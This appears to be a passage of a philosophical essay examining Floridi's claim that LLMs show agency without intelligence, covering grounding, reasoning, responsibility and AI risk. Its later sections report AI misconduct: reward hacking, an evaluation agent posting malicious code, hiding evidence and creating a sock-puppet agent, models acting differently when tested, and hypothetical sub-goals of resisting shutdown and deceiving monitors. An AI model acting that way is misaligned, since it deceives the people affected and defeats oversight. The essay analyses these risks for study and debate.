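People also have experience, which the authors draw as an arrow directly from the person to the world. The LLM has no such arrow. It learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that Paris is the capital of France. The people who wrote its training text had already connected "Paris" to Paris by seeing things, being in causal contact with them, and answering to other people for what they said. On this account, LLMs "circumvent" the grounding problem rather than solve it, because they use words that people have grounded for them.

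The notation adds less to this argument than it appears to. It defines the last step of the LLM route, from output to meaning, as something the user does, much as van Lier has the user supply the understanding. The diagram therefore cannot also be evidence that the model interprets nothing, so the argument depends on the claim about experience.

New discoveries also fit the definition of soundness poorly. Before October 2026, no human had derived the Yang–Mills proof from the existing literature, and perhaps none could have. If P_human contains only what real people could work out, the proof may count as a hallucination even though it is correct. If P_human contains everything that follows from the literature, the proof is sound, but the LLM route actually produced a result that the human route contained only in theory.

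Harnad thinks "circumvent" is too kind a word. In a reply, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he says that LLMs are cheating, with "a superhuman database of crib notes". He also distinguishes an LLM from a person who has never been to Paris. A dictionary can teach someone new words only if they already know the words in the definitions, so they must learn some words another way. Harnad's work on dictionaries suggests that as few as 1,000 might be enough. Children learn such words by handling things and finding out when they are wrong, and can then learn the rest from descriptions, whereas an LLM has only the descriptions.

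### Do LLMs process only form?

It is fairly clear that LLMs receive only form, at least when they are trained on text alone. Whether they represent only form is a separate question, and the white puzzle analogy blurs the two. The shapes of jigsaw pieces have nothing to do with the picture, so a machine could assemble *The School of Athens* and learn nothing about what it depicts. The form of text, however, carries information about the world. According to the grounding paper itself, regularities in human writing mirror the structure of the world because words for causally related things occur together.

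The same paper discusses an experiment in which Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such information inside models. They kept the tokens that described a scene separate from the tokens of the language about it, and measured how strongly a model predicted a word when the scene matched. A matching scene strengthened the prediction by more than the words' tendency to occur together could explain. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the input to another. These heads collected information about the scene and moved it to the position where the model was about to predict the word. When the researchers disabled some of them, the predictions got worse.

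Floridi and colleagues reply that the "scene" was only more data, either text or pixels, so the model had linked one representation to another, not a word to the world. They say the same about robots, which process sensor readings. But a human brain doesn't receive snow either, only nerve signals from the eyes and skin. To distinguish brains from robots, they appeal to the "experiential access" that people have. This changes the premise from "LLMs process only form" to "LLMs have no experience". The new premise may well be true, but it concerns consciousness, and someone could accept it and still think that LLMs grasp meanings. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) takes that position, arguing that the Chinese room fails to distinguish competence with meaning from conscious awareness of meaning.

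The claim that LLMs have no contact with the world is also weaker for AI agents. When an agent deletes a file, the file it referred to is gone, and if it was the wrong one, the next program the agent runs may crash. Floridi and colleagues count the output of such tools as more content for the model to read. That seems right for words like "snow", but for words like "file" and "crash" it is less obvious what contact a programmer has that the agent lacks.

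Floridi's premise has independent support. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues for the claim in its title and rejects two objections: that an LLM gets meaning by deferring to human speakers, and that the relations among its internal concepts are enough to give them meaning. It still allows that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what LLMs write. The experiment by Wu and colleagues rules out only the cruder view that the model just tracks which words occur together.

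### Does intelligence require a grasp of meaning?

Many computer scientists would reject this premise. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. On that definition, "agency without intelligence" is close to a contradiction, because an agent that succeeds is intelligent to that degree, whatever goes on inside it. A definition in Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* goes further by making intelligence the capacity to carry out functions "flexibly and adaptively" in interaction with an environment, which is nearly what Floridi and Sanders required for agency in 2004.

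Definitions like these are easy to meet, and even a chess program meets them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argue from breadth instead. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, contrasts their view with Floridi's and summarises their case: the leading LLMs cover many topics and tasks in many languages, handle images and sound as well as text, can connect to robots, and are good at learning. The two predict that people will look back on these models, including ChatGPT, as the first true examples of artificial general intelligence. Breadth does distinguish LLMs from chess programs and dishwashers, which do one thing in surroundings that people built for the purpose. It also makes Floridi's comparison with "a toaster", from the 2022 essay, seem strained.

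However, there is a good reason not to judge intelligence by performance alone. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length and looks up the next one. It would pass the Turing test, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. So whether a system is intelligent must depend partly on how it gets its results, and Floridi is right about this against Russell. But Block's machine could never exist, because there are far too many possible conversations to store. An LLM has to answer questions that nobody has asked before, so it needs some way of working out the answers.

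Whether language models reason is disputed. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Floridi and his co-authors point out that the models produce these steps by predicting tokens, as they do all their output. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts that the process imitates human thinking out loud, is brittle and lacks common sense, but still counts it as a form of reasoning because the model tests and revises its own steps. This view has some merit. A simulated addition gives the actual sum, unlike a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, and proof seems more like addition in this respect.

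Cappelen and Dever go furthest, claiming that LLMs such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, though they set aside consciousness. Most others in this debate argue about one mental capacity at a time, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes. Cappelen and Dever reject the move from "it is just predicting tokens" to "so it does not understand", which they call the "Just an X" fallacy. Describing a system's low-level workings does not settle what the whole system can do, and one could as easily say that a brain is just cells exchanging chemicals. They also attack what they call "Games of Lacks", in which a critic says that LLMs lack something, such as a body or grounding, and declares it essential to thought. In each case they argue either that LLMs have it or that thinking doesn't need it.

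The "Just an X" objection works against any argument that infers a lack of understanding directly from token prediction. It works less well against Harnad, who explains why words need sensorimotor grounding and what would provide it. Refuting an argument against LLM beliefs also doesn't show that LLMs have beliefs.

### A finding or a definition?

Floridi's answer to all of this, from the 2022 essay, is that if someone calls the fast processing of data "thinking" to win the argument, "then we are having a linguistic debate".

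If defining intelligence so that LLMs have it is a verbal trick, so is defining it so that they can't. Floridi told Public Seminar that more than twenty kinds of intelligence are in use and that there is no single definition. In the 2022 essay he quotes with approval Turing's remark that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Yet he answers "no" to that question on the same page, and his answer is meaningless if the question is.

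His papers also leave very little that could count against his view. He takes an LLM's failures as a sign that it does not understand. When an LLM does better than people, he and his co-authors suggest that it has seen enough examples. In the paper on reasoning, they treat newer models' more coherent answers as a more convincing imitation. They also say that if future models included an engine for abduction, this would only reinforce their point, because it would show that LLMs had needed one.

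Harnad agrees that today's LLMs understand nothing, but he thinks a robot that passed a test he calls T3 would have the grounding they lack. T3 extends the ordinary Turing test, which he calls T2, to robots. To pass it, a machine must match a normal human both in conversation and in what it can do with the things its words refer to. Floridi and colleagues allow that it is "philosophically contentious" whether enough sensorimotor contact could ever amount to grounding. But they expect no grounding in a system that works on representations and does not have experiences, and passing T3 would not convince them that a robot had it.

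A thesis about processes need not be judged by performance. Biologists have substantive reasons for saying that a whale is not a fish, however well it swims. But they can also say what they would have to find inside an animal to change their minds. Floridi has not said what someone would have to find inside an LLM to change his. When Wu and colleagues found a mechanism that connects words to scenes, he and his co-authors classed it as a more elaborate form of circumvention.

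Floridi's thesis therefore combines a finding with a definition. The finding is that a system trained to predict text can do a very wide range of tasks that people do by understanding them, apparently without experiencing anything. Few people expected this, and it could have turned out false. The definition is that nothing without experience counts as intelligent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the whole dispute to disagreements about what language and cognition are. If they are right, Floridi will not change his mind because models improve, and he will not persuade his critics by citing the models' mistakes.

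## What the thesis implies about the risks of AI

Floridi concludes that since AI understands nothing, it will not take over the world, and people should worry instead about what other people do with it. In the 2022 essay, he compares the future of AI to a dark room, where some people panic about monsters when they should turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture.

### Singularitarians and AItheists

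Floridi calls the people who fear monsters "Singularitarians", after the singularity, a supposed turning point at which machines leave human intelligence behind. He attributes three "dogmas" to them:

1. Some form of artificial ultraintelligence is likely, or at least not impossible, in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
3. The present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or to make sure that it is benign.

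Floridi accepts that ultraintelligence would put humanity in deep trouble if it appeared, but adds that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse would be even worse. His case therefore rests on his discussion of the first dogma, where he distinguishes logical possibility from plausibility. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, which is a very weak condition. Bertrand Russell's china teapot, orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars and too small for any telescope to detect, is possible in this sense. An earthquake in Japan is possible in a much stronger sense, because there is evidence for expecting one. Floridi thinks ultraintelligence is possible only in the weak sense, since he sees nothing in current or foreseeable computer science that makes it even remotely plausible.

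He also rejects two arguments from past progress. He argues that people having once wrongly thought flying was impossible doesn't make true AI likely, because the same reasoning would make immortality likely. He adds that exponential growth doesn't have to continue, and illustrates this with a joke from *The Economist* that turkeys, which had more than doubled in weight since 1929, would be as big as humans in 150 years.

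These are good objections to careless forecasts, but Floridi's own forecast is much stronger than they can support. He criticises experts who say that true AI will not come "for a long time", because if it were merely distant, "we should panic. Immediately." His answer is "not now, not never". His reasons are that nobody knows how to begin engineering true AI and that people barely understand their own brains. But on his own account, engineers can build a machine that does a task better than people do without understanding how people do it.

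Floridi rejects the "AItheists" just as firmly. They conclude that because genuine AI does not exist, AI causes no problems and everyone can relax and enjoy the gadgets. He replies that machines without intelligence already have huge effects on how people live.

### Misuse, overuse and underuse

Floridi warns that people may "misuse, overuse, or underuse" their technologies, not that machines will rise up. He says the problem is H.A.L., "humanity at large", rather than HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He doesn't define the three kinds of error, but he lists five tasks that suggest what he means. People should make AI good for the environment, treat people as ends and never merely as means, share the benefits of automation while society bears its costs, keep AI's predictions from undermining freedom, and let AI make them more human. Using predictions to manipulate voters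 would presumably be misuse, and failing to use AI against disease would be underuse.

Floridi considers the fear of superintelligence an irresponsible distraction from problems such as climate change and the lack of safely managed drinking water, which affected 2.2 billion people in 2019. These problems deserve attention, but that doesn't show that the danger from superintelligence is unreal.

By 2025 Floridi's main worry was corporate power. He told Public Seminar that the few companies holding most of people's data are also building the AI that exploits it. In his view, these companies answer only to markets, and there is too little competition for customers to make them behave better. He fears manipulation and a future closer to *Brave New World* than to *1984*, in which people consume contentedly while companies decide what they enjoy. He wants Europe to create alternatives, and thinks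 its ability to plan legislation over five or ten years is an advantage.

In the same interview he calls the singularity "akin to astrology" and recommends laughing at it instead of debating it. He suggests pointing out how AI struggles with simple tasks. This advice relies on the argument from failure and has become less convincing over time.

### Who answers for harm

If an AI system has no mind, blaming it makes no sense. Floridi and Sanders therefore separate *accountability* from *responsibility*. An agent is accountable for a good or evil if it is the source. It is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, such as knowing what it is doing and meaning to do it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried climber is the source of something good, although the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and killed him anyway, so he was accountable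 without being responsible.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* treats morality as a threshold, so that people can judge agents without examining their minds. People choose a measure and a tolerance, and an agent is good if all its actions stay within that tolerance. For an email filter, the measure could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. If an agent does harm, Floridi and Sanders propose that its keepers monitor and modify it, disconnect it, or delete it without a backup. They don't regard modification as punishment. They also suggest that most of a professional code for software engineers could apply to the software itself, and that society may need agencies to police artificial agents.

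This approach lets engineers deal with a harmful system without first settling whether it thinks. But deleting a program that killed a patient doesn't settle who should compensate the patient's family. Floridi and Sanders reject the view that one can always trace such harm to particular people. Teams write software using components of uncertain origin, managers influence the result, and the program may change after its release. They say an organisation will sometimes be accountable.

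*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* is stricter, holding the designer fully responsible at least when an agent cannot modify the table of rules controlling it. By this standard, the developer of an LLM with fixed weights would bear that responsibility, even though nobody wrote the weights by hand. Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent rewrites its own notes and procedures.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton expect responsibility to lie with the producer or the user for the near future. But they see a gap when neither is at fault. For example, a self-driving car that has passed every safety standard might still cause an accident even though its human co-pilot takes due care. They suggest regulating AI agents somewhat like corporations, which the law can fine or break up without assuming they have a unified psyche.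 A penalty might restrict an AI agent's resources or freedom of action.

Comparing AI agents to companies suits Floridi and Sanders, who already count companies as agents. But a company has assets from which to compensate its victims, and an AI agent usually has none. Someone else must pay, and the producer is the obvious choice because it can also change the design.

Floridi does not set out a liability rule in these texts. The lecture abstract from Moritz College of Law says only that the decoupling matters for "design, governance, and regulation". Still, nothing in the thesis lets a company escape responsibility by blaming its software. Floridi also complains about unaccountable companies, so his position seems to be that engineers should correct the machine while the company answers to society.

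### Good's machine without the intelligence

After comparing AI with a dishwasher once more, Floridi concludes that "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded". Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. No foreseeable AI system will have intelligence.
2. Only a system with intelligence could escape human control.
3. So no foreseeable AI system will escape human control.

Floridi doesn't state the second premise, and it conflicts with his thesis. If a machine can win at Go and land an aircraft without understanding anything, it is unclear why it would need understanding to copy itself to another computer or talk a guard into opening a door. A person would need understanding to do these things, but Floridi's point is that we can't infer from this what a machine needs.

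The fear Floridi attacks goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

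Good defines an ultraintelligent machine by how its performance compares with people's, and his definition doesn't mention understanding. Chess is an intellectual activity when a person plays it, and Floridi agrees that programs surpass people at it.

One can therefore restate Good's argument in Floridi's terms. Suppose a machine is "ultracapable" if it outperforms every person at every task for which people need intelligence. Designing machines is such a task, so an ultracapable machine could design a more capable one, and so on. The process might stall, as Floridi's remarks about growth curves suggest, but not for lack of understanding. He jokes that current machines have zero intelligence and that adding zeros always gives zero. That may be true of intelligence as he defines it, but the machines' capabilities have kept growing.

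Floridi has a better defence in his idea of enveloping, which means adapting an environment to suit machines. Mindless machines succeed where people have done this, and nobody has done it for the task of defeating humanity. The defence has some force, since an AI system that seized every computer would still need someone to repair the power stations. But it is a claim about what machines can do, so it has to be checked against their performance. The envelope also keeps growing. Banks, communications and much of industry already run on software, where AI agents work best.

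The worry about AI's risks requires only that artificial agents can show goal-directed behaviour, which Floridi and Sanders allow. Floridi could also say that machines want nothing, but this would not answer the worry. A chess program protects its queen without wanting to win, because losing the queen makes checkmate less likely.

### The risk from systems that act

In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton explain how this worry arises from what makes AI agents useful. An agent has to form its own sub-goals because its user can't specify every step, just as a taxi passenger names a destination and leaves the turns to the driver. The agent might form dangerous sub-goals, such as protecting itself from being switched off, deceiving those who monitor it, or secretly diverting resources to its task. AI agents also haven't inherited the evolved social dispositions that restrain humans.

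Chai and Railton still agree with Floridi that, for now, the greatest threat may come from the people who design, train and misuse these systems. They add that giving users complete control would not make AI safe, since some users have malicious aims. They take both dangers seriously, and Floridi's account of agency allows him to do the same.

Paul Christiano's warning is much more urgent. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that Floridi credited in the editorial with giving ChatGPT its new agency. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover in *Driverless*: AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and anyone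 who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't require the systems to understand anything.

In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He gave about a one-in-three chance that the current trajectory would produce superintelligence within a year. These are one expert's judgements, and nobody has a way to calculate such odds. Floridi complains that Singularitarians choose dates too distant to prove them wrong, but this does not apply to a forecast for 2029.

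Christiano worries because training rewards a model for scoring well, which is not the same as helping. A model can earn a good rating by solving the user's problem or by making it look solved, and a more capable model has more ways to make it look solved. Floridi inferred from the success of this training that a system can learn to act well without understanding. Christiano worries about what else a system will learn to do to raise its score, and both could be right.

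His example, as Field retells it, comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. It then hid the evidence from the software's maintainer and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. Even if Floridi is right that the agent didn't know what a lie is, its messages could deceive the maintainer. The incident was far from a takeover, since the agent was pursuing a task people had given it, but it is hard to describe as misuse.

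Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. This is a problem for the threshold that Floridi and Sanders proposed, because an agent that stays within the tolerance only while someone is measuring would count as good until it did harm.

### When a team is less safe than one agent

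Some failures of AI agents involve no deception. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100.

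The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases, so a program had to treat at least 27 patients to meet the safety goal. That alone put the average cost at about $1,445, so the agents could not fully meet both goals.

The basic team had a manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. Teams generally caught fewer cases than single agents, but the gap varied greatly:

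| Model | Sepsis cases caught: team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 59 percentage points fewer |
| Opus 4.7 | about 36 points fewer |
| Opus 4.6 | about 35 points fewer |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points fewer |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point fewer |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others are also present. The teams were less likely to test the whole program, discover that it would harm patients, or try to fix it after discovering the harm. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of it. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours by reading the transcripts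 with access to each run's outcome. This could have biased the labels, although the model had to quote evidence for each one.

The explanation worked less well in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points on this task, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the difference only for Opus 4.7. The study also covers only Anthropic's models.

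Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

Agency explains these results better than intelligence does. The single agent and the team members ran on the same model, so any understanding the model has was the same in both cases. The difference was in how the work was divided. Floridi and Sanders can describe this difference because their criteria apply to groups as well as individuals. They can treat the team as an agent with its own safety record without assuming that its members feel responsible for anything.

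The results fit poorly with the fear of an AI takeover, since the coders tended to stay within their assigned tasks when they should have stepped outside them. They also fit poorly into Floridi's categories of misuse, overuse and underuse. For example, a hospital could test a single agent, find it safe, and in good faith deploy a team of the same agents, and the team could miss far more cases of sepsis than the single agent would.
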